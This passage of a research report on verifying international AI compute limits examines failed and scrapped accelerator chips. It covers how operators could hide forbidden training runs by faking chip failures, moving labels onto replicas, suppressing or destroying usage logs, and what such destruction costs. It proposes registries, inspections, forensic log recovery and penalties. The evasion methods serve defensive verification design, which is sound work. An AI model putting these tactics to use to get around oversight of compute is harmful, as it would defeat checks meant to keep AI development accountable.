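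Off-site copies of the logs contain only what the chips recorded. If someone had disabled logging on some chips, a fire would destroy the physical evidence of tampering, and the remote server would show only that those chips had sent nothing. With random snapshots, about 100 of 2,000 working chips would send nothing in 30 days. If 600 had sent nothing, the operator would have to explain what the other 500 were doing. A verifier that asks about such chips every month can inspect them before a fire destroys them.

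## Tracking failed, returned and scrapped chips

After a technician removes a failed chip from a server, it usually goes back to the maker or on to a repair shop, a dealer or a shredder. Each handover creates a record, often at a company other than the operator, and a verifier can check these records against each other and against the chip itself. But each handover is also a chance to pass off a working chip as a failed one.

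### From the fault alert to the shredder

| Step | Who holds the part | Record | How an operator could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault alert | Operator | System log, health-check result | Provoke or invent a fault on a working chip |
| Removal | Operator | Repair ticket, stock record | Pull a working chip and write a ticket for it |
| Diagnosis | Operator, advised by the maker | Diagnostic result, support case | Run the test on another chip that really is faulty |
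| Return | Carrier, then server maker or chip maker | Return authorisation, shipping papers | Send another dead part with the first one's labels |
| Repair or refurbishment | Maker or independent repairer | Test report, new stock entry | Put the chip back to work under a new identity |
| Resale | Dealer or new owner | Invoice, customs papers | Sell a working chip as scrap to a company it controls |
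| Shredding | Operator or recycler | Certificate of destruction | Shred a substitute |

A return to Nvidia begins with a numbered support case. Under Nvidia's enterprise support terms, an engineer must confirm through troubleshooting that the part needs to go back before the return material authorisation (RMA) process can start. Much of the evidence comes from the customer's own machine. Nvidia's *RMA Process* (2023) lists a health monitor, a program called Field Diagnostic and a script that gathers system logs. According to Nvidia's *RMA Policy*, Field Diagnostic determines whether a GPU qualifies for return. An operator could test a faulty chip and submit the result as evidence that a healthy one had failed. Requiring the tested chip to sign the result cryptographically would prevent this, but a chip that does not start cannot produce a signature.

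A chip can also qualify for return while it still works. One of Nvidia's criteria is a row-remapping failure, a memory fault that usually leaves the chip usable. Such a chip's log should normally be readable, so a warranty return does not by itself explain a missing log.

The maker's own test is the most useful record in the chain, because the operator does not write it. According to Nvidia's 2023 guide, the test is meant to reproduce the failure and find its cause. If the maker finds nothing wrong, the operator may still have been honest. *GPU Hardware Failure*, a support page from the server builder Exxact, describes GPUs that passed Exxact's bench tests but were replaced anyway because the customer could reproduce the failure in the field. In another case, a replacement card also failed before anyone found the real fault elsewhere in the machine. The verifier should therefore compare the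 share of an operator's returns that test clean with the share at other operators.

Nvidia may deliver a replacement before it gets the failed part back, and it decides whether to replace the whole product or only a part. If it replaces an eight-chip server because one chip failed, seven working chips could leave the data center under one failure report. The customer must ship the old equipment within ten days of receiving the replacement, and Dell sets the same deadline for its own parts. Until the old equipment ships, the customer has both.

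The verifier can also check whether the operator claimed a warranty replacement for a chip it reported dead, which is a simple test of motive. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU under a warranty that normally lasts three years, according to industry sources in BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). An operator that reports a one-year-old chip as dead and never claims a replacement is giving up an expensive part. It may have a good reason, such as secrecy, but it should be able to explain it.

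### Customers who keep their failed parts

Some customers don't want to return a failed part because it might still hold their data, and server makers sell them the right to keep it. The maker then never tests the part, so the verifier loses an independent diagnosis of the failure.

Dell's *Keep Your GPU* is one such service. Federal customers return a failed GPU by default but can pay to keep it. Dell's ordinary retention service excludes GPUs and the baseboards that carry them, according to *Keep Your Hard Drive for Enterprise/Keep Your Components for Enterprise* (2023). Dell also monitors failure rates under that service and may refuse a customer whose claims are well above the normal rate for the part. This is a commercial version of the count test described earlier, which needs data from many customers that Dell already has.

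Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), another server maker, has a broader option that lets customers keep failed memory, cards, processors and system boards. They must tell HPE before the replacement, send it the details printed on the part's label, and then destroy the part or permanently remove it from production. The option applies only to parts that HPE replaces because they malfunctioned, so the operator must first get HPE to accept that the part is faulty. After that, HPE relies on the customer's statements and the label details.

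### When the rules call for shredding

The main American guidance on erasing data is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, or SP 800-88, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Revision 2, published in September 2025, distinguishes three levels of sanitisation. *Clearing* a device means overwriting or resetting it with ordinary commands, which defeats simple attempts at recovery. *Purging* it makes recovery infeasible even for a well-equipped laboratory, but may leave the device usable. *Destroying* it makes recovery equally infeasible and the device unusable. Revision 2 mostly refers readers to other standards for the techniques that suit each kind of device.

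A technician can clear or purge a working board by sending it a command. A board that will not start cannot carry out the command, so the cautious choice is to shred it. An honest operator may therefore destroy exactly the boards whose logs an inspector could not read in the ordinary way, and have a certificate of destruction for each one. The certificate is evidence that the operator followed a normal procedure, but not evidence of what the chip did before it failed.

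An agreement could exempt the on-chip log from sanitisation without exposing trade secrets, because Shavit's log holds hashes, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a model's weights from a hash. The chip's large working memory loses its contents without power anyway. If designers put the log in a separate storage chip on the board, a technician could remove that chip under supervision and shred the rest.

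The host's disks are harder to handle because they hold the model's shards. HPE's *Data Privacy & Media Handling* prohibits customers from returning media that hold sensitive data. The customer must sanitise the disk, encrypt it or keep it. Encryption suits a verifier best, because an encrypted disk can be kept in a sealed store without revealing its contents. The operator would have to give a copy of the key to someone both sides trust, because otherwise the operator could later report the key as lost.

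### Fake servers and repaired chips

The best-documented case of substitution involves servers that were supposedly in storage. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The defendants allegedly sent large numbers of them on to China in unmarked boxes and staged thousands of non-working replicas in their place.

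The replicas were allegedly used in both an August 2025 audit by the manufacturer and a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Before the Commerce inspection, surveillance cameras recorded two men loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas and their boxes. One defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during that inspection, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

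One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro was not a defendant and cut ties with all three. Its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), so his role remains an allegation. In a separate case, prosecutors have charged three people with trying to smuggle chips to China through Thailand (US Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*).

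Dead chips, like stored servers, are easy to fake because nobody expects them to be running. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that inspectors test whether equipment works, check labels for tampering, and confirm a chip's identity by powering it on and having it respond using its built-in cryptographic key. A dead chip fails the first test whether or not it is genuine, and it cannot respond to the identity check.

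A chip that has really failed may be repaired and used again. About a dozen companies in China repair advanced Nvidia chips that American rules bar from sale there, BNN Bloomberg reported in July 2025. One said it repaired up to 500 a month and charged $1,400 to $2,800 for each. Another said it could repair up to 200 a month for about a tenth of the original price. If both worked at full capacity, they would repair 8,400 chips a year, about twice the 4,030 in the hidden run from Shavit's example. Perhaps few of these chips were written off elsewhere, since many wore out in Chinese data centres. But the trade shows that a chip sold as scrap can be worth repairing, and that there is a market where an operator could buy real dead chips to hand in as substitutes.

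Repairers fix memory faults and replace broken parts, so a repaired board could carry one chip's label and another chip's components. The verifier has to check both. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, so it has no return records for them. A verifier there would need records from the repair shops, which are reluctant to draw official attention.

### Registries that follow a chip to its end

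Researchers have proposed chip registries for several years, mainly to stop smuggling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggested that chip makers, sellers and resellers report transfers and that each chip get a physical identifier during production. How to add one cheaply without harming the chip was an open question. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues describe a central database of serial numbers, owners, declared uses and transfers, backed by audits and surprise inspections. Ansari rates a registry that runs from fabrication to destruction as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. For chips already in use, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a census based on chip makers' records.

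To help explain missing logs, the registry also needs to record when chips fail or are repaired, resold or destroyed. A refurbished chip may return with an empty log, so the registry should record who reset it and when. Otherwise, the new owner could not show that the log wasn't erased to hide how the chip was used.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the latest holder on record be responsible for a diverted chip. This is a good default for failed chips too. An operator that says it scrapped a chip would remain responsible for it until someone else signed for it or witnessed its destruction. The paper also argues that random audits would probably be enough, because a frontier training run needs a great many chips.

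That argument depends on the limit the verifier is enforcing. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training runs spread over small sites with ordinary internet connections. Two sites with 16 H100s each could within two years exceed 10²⁴ operations, a limit proposed for an international agreement. Those 32 chips are less than a tenth of the failures expected each year in an established fleet of 100,000, even at the lowest failure rate. Reaching 10²⁶ operations the same way would take about 75,000 H100s, too many for any operator to pass off as ordinary scrap. Random audits of failed chips are therefore adequate if the limit is high, but the registry has to account for nearly every chip if it is low.

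### A rule for failed chips

The following procedure would fit existing warranty practice. The time limits are suggestions.

1. *Report.* Within three days of taking a chip out of use, the operator reports its serial number, position and fault. If the chip still starts, the operator sends the verifier its log before removing it.
2. *Hold.* The operator puts the part in a numbered, tamper-evident bag and stores it for up to ten days in a room with a camera. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose cameras to ensure that declared chips stay in their data centres, and the storeroom should be included.
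3. *Inspect.* The verifier picks parts at random and compares the label, the markings on the processor and, where possible, the chip's electronic identity with the registry.
4. *Release.* The part goes back to the maker, which reports the serial number and test result directly to the verifier, or the operator destroys it in front of a witness.
5. *Reconcile.* Every quarter the verifier compares the operator's reports with the maker's receipts and the witnesses' records.

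*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors choose chips by their identifiers, often at short notice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests having a named chip shipped to an embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Under either method, the selection should include chips that the registry lists as failed.

The third step is weakest for parts that do not start, because labels can be moved between parts and a dead chip cannot authenticate itself. Ansari mentions identifying chips by tiny manufacturing variations, but reading those variations electronically also requires a chip that responds. The maker could photograph each processor's surface at the factory, and an inspector could later compare a dead part with its photograph. An X-ray would expose a replica with no processor inside.

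Even imperfect inspections deter substitution if they happen often enough. If an operator reports 1,000 failures in a year and hands over substitute parts for 50 of them, an inspector who examines 45 of the 1,000 parts at random has a 90% chance of drawing at least one substitute, but must still recognise it.

The witness must watch the part from the moment someone opens the bag until it enters the shredder, because nobody can match the fragments to a serial number afterwards. Live video would be cheaper than a visit but easier to stage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that remote inspectors ask staff to do something unpredictable, such as hold up a code, to show that the video is live.

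Suppose that of the 1,000 reported failures, makers confirm receiving 850 chips, witnesses saw 110 destroyed, and 25 are still in storage. The verifier should treat the remaining 15 as working chips with missing logs until the operator finds them, even if repair tickets list them as failed.

### How much storage this takes

At the permanent failure rates estimated earlier, a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce 400 to 3,000 failed parts a year. A ten-day hold would keep 11 to 82 of them in the storeroom at a time. Operators on Nvidia's or Dell's terms may already keep failed parts that long, so they need not lose their warranty replacements because of the hold.

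Laboratory work takes longer. If the verifier kept one part in ten for 90 days, it would have 10 to 74 in storage. If it kept every part that long, it would have roughly 100 to 740. If each part needs a 10-litre padded box, 740 boxes take up 7.4 cubic metres, less than a quarter of a 20-foot shipping container. Missing the return deadline is a bigger problem than storage space. Unless makers agreed to wait for sealed parts, an operator might have to pay for up to 3% of its fleet again each year.

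A defect shared by many boards would overwhelm these arrangements. If a maker recalled 20,000 boards from one fleet, they would fill about six containers, and holding them for 90 days would delay repairs that the operator urgently needs. The verifier could instead let the operator return the boards under seal and inspect its sample at the maker's warehouse.

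## Recovering logs from dead or damaged chips

A failed part in the storeroom may still hold a readable log. The one-in-five share of unreadable logs used in the earlier count test was a guess. The true share depends on where the log is stored on the board and how hard the verifier tries to read it.

### What an accelerator board remembers

An accelerator's main memory loses its contents without power, so a log kept on the board needs non-volatile memory. Nvidia's boards already have a small amount, called the InfoROM, which stores configuration and state data in flash memory. Flash holds data as electric charge trapped in tiny cells.

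The InfoROM holds the board's part number, its power settings, a record of memory errors, and "black box" data that includes the total time the driver has run on the GPU. On older GPUs, the driver records the number and addresses of uncorrectable memory errors, according to Nvidia's *Dynamic Page Retirement*. Newer GPUs record row remappings, and a management side channel can report their count without going through the driver, according to Nvidia's *User Visible Statistics*.

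These entries can help check an operator's account of a failure. A GPU that supposedly died in its first week should not show 9,000 hours of running time, and one that supposedly died of memory errors should have some on record. But the InfoROM contains nothing about what the chip computed, and it is not tamper-evident. Nvidia's *Xid Errors* describes a wear-protection setting that stops the driver from updating the InfoROM. An operator could use that setting to keep new entries out, and the main trace would be fault code 93 in a system log that the operator also controls. Software can check the InfoROM's checksums, according to Nvidia's *cuda.core.system.InforomInfo*, but a checksum only catches accidental corruption, because someone who alters the data can usually recompute it.

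A usage log would fit in a similar chip. An accelerator that logs one snapshot hash every ten days would produce about 183 hashes in five years. At 32 bytes each, a common length, they would take up less than 6 kilobytes. Adding a signature, a time and a serial number to each would bring the total to about 20 kilobytes.

A log stored inside the processor is harder to alter than one on a separate flash chip, but it may be lost if the processor fails. Chips made with the most advanced processes also rarely contain flash, only small arrays of one-time fuses. A separate flash chip is easier to read after a failure, but it is also easier for the operator to rewrite or replace, so its log entries need signatures.

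### Which failures take the log with them

Nobody appears to have published a recovery trial on failed accelerators. The ratings below are estimates based on which parts each failure damages.

| Failure | Log in a separate flash chip | Log inside the processor |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped off the bus | Very likely readable | Likely, if another server can start the chip |
| Failed control processor | Very likely | Likely after a reboot, unlikely if the fault is permanent |
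| Failed main memory | Very likely | Likely, because the processor may still start |
| Failed power stage | Likely, unless a surge reached the flash | Uncertain |
| Cracked package | Likely, if only the processor cracked | Unlikely |
| Burned board | Depends on how hot the flash became | Very unlikely |

A GPU that has dropped off the bus may not be broken. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support page on GPUs that vanish from a server, often traces the fault to a retimer, a part that cleans up signals between the processor and the GPU. Cutting and restoring the power may bring the GPUs back. Faults in a GPU's control processor also look worse than they are. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that over 99% of these faults left the GPU in an error state, but the remedy was to reboot the server.

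Power stages convert the board's supply to the low voltage the processor needs. If a power stage stops conducting, the processor loses power but the flash memory is unharmed, whereas a short circuit in the power stage can send a destructive voltage into both.

The flash can also fail while the rest of the board works. Nvidia has separate fault codes for failures to read, write and erase it, and for a damaged InfoROM file system. Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle the infoROM Error?* tells customers to do nothing about a corrupted InfoROM if their services still run. An honest operator might therefore run a chip for months without noticing that its log had become unreadable. A verifier who read the log regularly would catch this early.

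### From a restart to an electron microscope

A laboratory would normally start with the cheapest method. Of the last two methods in the table, one permanently damages the board and the other permanently damages the memory chip.

| Method | What it needs | Published time or cost | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore power | The original server | Minutes to hours | None published |
| Move to a test board | A working server or carrier board of the right model | None published | None published |
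| Read the flash in place | Test clip, chip programmer, datasheet | None published | None published |
| Remove the memory chip | Hot air or a milling machine, and a reader | 15 to 60 minutes; from about €171 | 245 of 259 chips |
| Image the silicon | Electron microscope, polishing tools, identical chips for practice | Equipment worth several hundred thousand euros | Every bit of one 16-kilobyte chip |

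A technician can read the flash memory in place even if almost everything else on the board has failed. The technician clips probes onto the memory chip's pins, powers the chip from an external source and copies its contents. If a short circuit elsewhere on the board interferes, the technician has to remove the chip first.

The best figures on removing memory chips to read them come from phones. *Chip-off Success Rate Analysis Comparing Temperature and Chip Type* (Ence, Runs Through and Cantrell, 2019) examined 259 removals at a crime laboratory in Utah. The laboratory failed to read 14 of the chips (5.4%). The average removal temperature was 221.6°C for both successes and failures, so hotter removal did not explain the failures. Melting the solder takes 15 to 30 minutes. Milling away the circuit board from behind takes 30 to 60 minutes but does not expose the chip to that heat. The equipment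 can be cheap. *New NAND Chip Attack Lets Attackers Uncover Secrets And Reverse Engineer Products* (Cyber Security News) puts the cost of one such attack at €170.83.

If log recovery failed at the same 5.4% rate on accelerators, the 1,000 permanent failures a quarter in the earlier example would leave about 54 unreadable logs instead of 200. With independent failures and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the alarm threshold would fall from 246 unreadable logs to 79. An operator who hid 34 logs would then have a 90% chance of setting off the alarm, compared with 64 logs before. Even if every failed part needed chip removal, at half an hour each, the work would occupy roughly one full-time technician. But the 5.4% comes from one laboratory and a different kind of device, so the verifier should measure its own rate on accelerators that failed under observation.

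When the memory chip is broken, a laboratory can try to read the charge in its cells directly. Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026), in *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*, did this with a Mercedes van's airbag computer. An electrical surge had blown visible holes in its processor and its memory chip, and four of the memory chip's eight pins no longer worked properly. They first practised on blank chips of the same type, which they filled with known data to learn where each bit is stored. Then they ground away the back of the damaged chip, chemically removed the last few micrometres of silicon, and photographed the charge in every cell with an electron microscope.

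The chip stores six error-correction bits for every 32 bits of data, and all of them matched. The data produced a full crash report when copied into a working airbag computer. The surge had melted metal and vaporised silicon a few hundred micrometres from the memory cells but did not change any of the stored data.

This is a single success on an old, simple chip with 130-nanometre features. Skorobogatov and Vertal expect smaller features to make the work harder and larger memories to require automation. That is a reason to store the usage log on a low-capacity memory chip of an older design, which would easily hold the log's 20 kilobytes.

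### Heat, wear and delay

Flash loses data because charge leaks out of its cells, faster when the chip is hot or worn. Engineers estimate the effect of heat with Arrhenius' law. If a chip spends a time $t_b$ at temperature $T_b$, the equivalent time at its normal temperature $T_r$ is

$$t_r = t_b \exp\!\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_r}-\frac{1}{T_b}\right)\right],$$

with temperatures in kelvin, $k$ Boltzmann's constant and $E_a$ an energy that depends on the material, here 1.1 electronvolts. Fukami, Ghose and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the reliability of chip-off forensic analysis of NAND flash memory devices*, calculated that the usual two minutes at 250°C would age the data by 833 years. When they baked two real chips, the extra errors matched only two to five years of storage. The formula gives about a year for one hour at 100°C. A board that warm smoke reached but flames did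 not should therefore keep its log.

Wear matters as much as heat. After baking, chips that had gone through only ten cycles of writing and erasing lost less than 1% of their pages, the units in which flash stores data. After 300 cycles, about 84% of pages had more errors than the standard correction could repair. Fukami and colleagues then adjusted the voltage used to read one of the chips to allow for the lost charge. This recovered every page at up to 1,000 cycles, but at 2,500 cycles half the pages were still unreadable. *Experimental Characterization, Optimization, and Recovery of Data Retention Errors* (2018) describes another remedy for pages that ordinary correction cannot repair. The method sorts cells by whether they leak charge quickly or slowly, then corrects the likely errors, which halves the error rate.

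A usage log with 37 entries a year would barely wear its chip, as long as frequently updated health data was stored elsewhere. The host's disks are more fragile because they repeatedly store large shards. At 4,000 cycles and without heating, one of the two chips had unrecoverable errors in 65% of its pages after a week and 92% after two. A laboratory with a backlog should copy worn disks before the accelerators' log chips.

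### What flight recorders survive

Under the current international standard, the protected memory in an aircraft flight recorder must survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in flames at 1,100°C, ten hours at 260°C and the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres. Steel or titanium armour and insulation keep the memory chips much cooler than the fire.

The recorders usually work, but not always. Investigators read all the data from Air France Flight 447 after its recorders had spent 23 months about 3,900 metres down in the Atlantic. Of the eight recorders on the aircraft hijacked on 11 September 2001, three gave usable data, one was too badly burned to read, and searchers never found the other four. After the Jeju Air crash in South Korea in December 2024, investigators recovered both recorders but found that they had stopped about four minutes before the impact, so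 there was no data from those minutes for the armour to protect.

Armouring every accelerator would be too expensive, but one protected box could store the hashes for a whole hall. A hall of 2,000 chips produces about 200 hashes a day, or 2.3 megabytes a year. An off-site copy would be cheaper, so the box makes sense mainly for a secure site with no outside connection. It would need a longer fire rating than an aircraft's flight recorder, since the Daejeon fire burned for most of a day.

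### When the key dies with the chip

A perfect copy of the memory is useless if the log is encrypted and the only key was inside the dead processor. Phone examiners already have this problem. In *Forensic recovery via chip-transplantation in samsung smartphones*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the small security chip from working Samsung phones. Without it, a phone with a lock pattern started but rejected the correct pattern, and one without a pattern never finished starting. To recover data from a wrecked phone of this kind, an examiner has to move the storage, main processor and security chip to a matching board, and all three must still work.

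Skorobogatov and Vertal argue that encryption would not stop a well-equipped laboratory from recovering data, because some memory controllers leak data and fine probes can tap signals inside a chip. A verifier should not count on being able to get around encryption this way. If a laboratory could extract an accelerator's signing key, the operator might also extract it and sign false logs.

The simpler solution is to leave the log unencrypted. Shavit's signed hashes do not expose the model, so the chip can store them in the open. Anyone can check the signatures with the chip's public key, which the maker can register before selling the chip, so the dead processor's private key is not needed. An operator could still delete the newest entries or restore an old copy of the flash, and serial numbers do not reveal entries missing from the end. Frequent readings limit how much the operator could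 remove.

The shards on the host's disks do need encryption. The operator and the verifier can divide the key instead of leaving a full copy with one trusted party. In one standard method, the key is the height at which a secret straight line crosses the vertical axis, and the operator, the verifier and a neutral third party each receive one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and reveal the key, but one point reveals nothing about it. (Real systems do this with whole numbers in modular arithmetic.) The other two parties can therefore still recover the key if a server dies or the operator claims to have lost its share. The operator has to accept that they could also read its shards without its consent. If it won't, the rule could require all three shares, and withholding one would then count as a refusal to cooperate.

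### Signs of deliberate damage

Failure analysis, the laboratory study of broken parts, can often identify how a part broke. Repeated heating and cooling gradually cracks solder joints, and long use at high current can open tiny gaps in a chip's wiring. Overheating discolours the board and separates its layers. Ordinary wear does not leave drill holes, tool marks, acid or fresh solder around a single chip, although a legitimate repair can leave fresh solder.

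Electrical damage is the hardest to interpret because an operator can produce it with a power supply. In the airbag case, Skorobogatov and Vertal traced the current from pin to pin and concluded that too high a voltage had probably destroyed the chips, but they could not establish the source of the voltage. Their best reconstruction starts with an electromagnetic pulse, because one damaged pin was not connected to any active part. On an accelerator, the analyst would check whether the power stage had failed too. A ruined processor with a working power stage suggests that the voltage came from somewhere else, such as an operator's test bench.

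The pattern across many boards can be more informative than any single board. Suppose the verifier sends 40 failed boards to a laboratory, which cannot read the log chips on 12. At the 5.4% failure rate from the Utah phones, the verifier should expect about two unreadable chips. The probability of 12 or more is below one in a million if the failures are independent. A shared power surge could explain the excess, but it should also have damaged other parts on the same supply, so it is a poor explanation if those parts are intact on board after board.

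No one has published how often findings on accelerators are inconclusive. Analysts can only look for causes that leave traces, and a blocked fan causes the same heat damage as a fan that someone switched off. In such a case, the physical evidence shows that the chip overheated but not why, so the verifier has to check the fan's control records and ask the staff.

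## What it costs to hide a training run by destroying chips

Destroying chips to hide a training run would be expensive for a large run but cheap for a small one. The verifier needs a rough estimate of the cost, because the cheaper it is to destroy logs, the heavier the penalty for missing logs has to be.

### How many logs would have to vanish

At its peak an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, though training might achieve only 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take

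$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4\times10^{15}\times 86{,}400}\approx 2.9 \text{ million chip-days},$$

or about 32,000 chips for 90 days. (The 4,030 chips in Shavit's example work at full speed for a year.)

At Shavit's rate of one snapshot every ten days, each chip would log about nine, and only about four of the 32,000 chips would happen to log none. Shavit points out that snapshots taken before the run passes the legal limit are not incriminating, because the operator could have stopped there. But even if the limit were half the size of the run, only about 360 chips would have no snapshot from the second half. To hide the run, the operator would have to lose the other 31,800 logs, whereas the honest fleet of 100,000 chips in the earlier example loses about 200 a quarter.

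The destruction also has to be nearly perfect, because one surviving log can expose the run. If each wrecked chip had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving a log that a laboratory could read, the verifier would have a 96% chance of recovering at least one log from 32,000 chips.

### What the chips are worth

Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, the front page of a trading site, lists the H100 at $25,860, though the site calls its sample quotes illustrative. That is near the bottom of the $25,000 to $35,000 range that Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives for a single new card. At Stoa's price, 32,000 chips are worth about $830 million.

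How much value a used chip has lost depends on how long chips last. Epoch AI, a research group, modelled the annual cost of a large data centre with chip lifespans of three and seven years. If an H100 lost value evenly, it would be worth $8,600 after two years with the shorter lifespan and $18,500 with the longer one. At those prices, the chips for the run would be worth $280 million to $590 million. Current rents support the higher figure. On 28 November an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A chip rented out all year at that rate would bring in about $25,800 before expenses, which is the price of a new one.

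Lost rent is an extra cost only while the operator waits for replacement chips, because a chip's price already reflects what it can earn. Without its 32,000 chips, the operator would lose about $2.3 million in rent a day, or $205 million over 90 days. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand rental capacity was sold out for every type of GPU in early 2026, so a long wait is plausible.

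Renting the chips for the hidden run would have cost the same $205 million. Destroying new chips afterwards therefore makes the run about five times as expensive, even if replacements arrive immediately.

### Slower runs, smaller runs and old chips

The longer a run takes, the fewer chips it needs, so destroying them costs less. The table uses Stoa's price for a new H100.

| Size of run | Chips for 90 days | Value | Chips for a year | Value |
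|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | $8 million | 79 | $2 million |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | $83 million | 790 | $20 million |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | $830 million | 7,900 | $205 million |

An established fleet of 100,000 chips would have 400 to 3,000 permanent failures a year. Destroying 79 more chips to hide a run of 10²⁴ operations would not stand out, but destroying the 7,900 needed to hide a run of 10²⁶ would. Destruction is therefore a serious threat to a limit of 10²⁴ operations, and much less of one to a limit of 10²⁶.

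Using older chips doesn't make a run of a given size cheaper to hide. An A100 is less than a third as fast as an H100, so the 90-day run would need about 103,000 A100s. At Stoa's price of $9,490 each, they would be worth $980 million. The same run would need only about 14,300 B200s, worth $630 million.

Destroying old chips is cheap only if their owner has no better use for them, and many owners have one. CoreWeave, a cloud company, has contracts for its A100s that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. James (2026) reported in June, in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, that five-year-old A100 servers were selling for up to $82,000 in China, where export controls make chips scarce. But Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that each new generation, arriving every 12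 to 18 months, lowers the price of the last. An operator short of electricity might also scrap working chips to free power for faster ones. It could time a hidden run for the final months before a planned replacement, then shred the chips on schedule at almost no extra cost. The verifier can prevent this by reading every log before it allows a chip to be retired.

An operator could also recover much of the cost by selling chips that it has reported as destroyed. Buyers have asked one marketplace for tens of thousands of used H100s and A100s at a time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). The costs in the table therefore apply only if someone independent witnesses the destruction.

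### When the operator can keep the chips

The figures above assume that the operator has to destroy a chip to destroy its log. If the logs are on the host computers, the operator only has to destroy the disks in about 4,000 servers, which would cost $4 million at an assumed $1,000 per server. If the operator collects the logs on a few shared servers, the cost is close to zero, because all 32,000 logs, at 20 kilobytes each, would take up only 640 megabytes.

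Even a log on the accelerator board may be cheap to destroy. If the log is in a separate flash chip, the operator could ruin that one part and keep the expensive processor.

The verifier could remove this saving by requiring the operator to surrender any accelerator whose log is unreadable. This would cost an honest operator little if the logs were stored on the board, since most of the accelerators it surrendered would be broken anyway. But if the logs were stored on the host and disks failed in four of every 100 servers a year, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would have to surrender 4,000 working ones annually, worth $103 million. Copying host logs to a server outside the operator's control is a better solution.

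### When destruction pays

Suppose the operator has finished a forbidden run and is deciding whether to destroy the logs. Let $F$ be the penalty for the violation and $M$ the penalty for the missing logs. The verifier proves the violation with probability $q_1$ if the logs survive and $q_0$ if they don't, since a whistleblower or power readings might still expose it. It penalises the missing logs with probability $m$. If destruction costs $K$, it pays when

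$$K + mM + q_0F < q_1F.$$

To make destruction unprofitable, the verifier therefore needs

$$M \ge \frac{(q_1-q_0)F-K}{m}.$$

Suppose the penalty for the violation is $5 billion, $q_1$ is 90%, $q_0$ is 10%, and the verifier is certain to notice and penalise the missing logs. The 90% is Shavit's target, and the other numbers are invented. An operator that leaves its logs alone expects to pay $4.5 billion. If the penalty for missing logs is $1 billion, an operator that destroys new H100s expects to pay $2.33 billion: $0.83 billion for the hardware, $1 billion for the missing logs and $0.5 billion for the remaining risk of exposure. Destroying the chips therefore saves the operator more than $2 billion.

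The penalty for missing logs would have to be at least $3.17 billion to remove that advantage. If the logs were on the hosts and cost only $4 million to destroy, the penalty would have to be $4 billion. If the verifier had only a 50% chance of noticing that on-chip logs were missing, the penalty would have to be $6.3 billion, more than the penalty for the violation itself. In general, the penalty for missing logs can't be much lower than the penalty for the violation they might hide, unless destruction is very expensive or other evidence is likely to expose the run anyway.

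Raising the penalty for the violation without raising the penalty for missing logs can increase the operator's incentive to destroy chips. If the penalty for the violation were $10 billion, destroying the chips would save the operator over $6 billion instead of $2 billion.

### What economists say about destroyed evidence

*Optimal Sanctions and the Incentive to Provide Evidence to Legal Tribunals* (Shavell, 1989) models the same choice in court cases. It assumes that people decide rationally what evidence to offer. In a model of this kind, people stay silent whenever their evidence would bring a heavier sanction than silence.

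The penalty for failing to produce a log need not depend on finding out what happened. In a 2001 model by Sanchirico, a fine depends on whether the accused presents evidence that costs more to produce for someone who has misbehaved. That difference in cost deters misbehaviour even if the court never learns the truth. Usage logs fit this model well because an honest operator can produce one at almost no cost, while a dishonest operator would have to forge it.

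In *Evidence Tampering*, Sanchirico (2004) asked how hard the law should try to stop people from destroying evidence. He imagines a manufacturer that chooses between a safe and an unsafe design, and later decides whether to destroy its test records. A heavier penalty for destruction would make manufacturers keep their records if destroying them had been barely worthwhile. But these manufacturers would be no worse off than before, because their losses in court would be about the same as their earlier losses from the expense of destroying records and the risk of punishment. The heavier penalty therefore gives them no new reason to choose the safe design.

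On this view, a higher penalty deters by making manufacturers who still destroy records pay more. As the penalty rises, fewer manufacturers expect to destroy records, so each further increase deters less. Sanchirico uses this argument to defend the American legal system against critics who think it is far too lenient about destroyed evidence.

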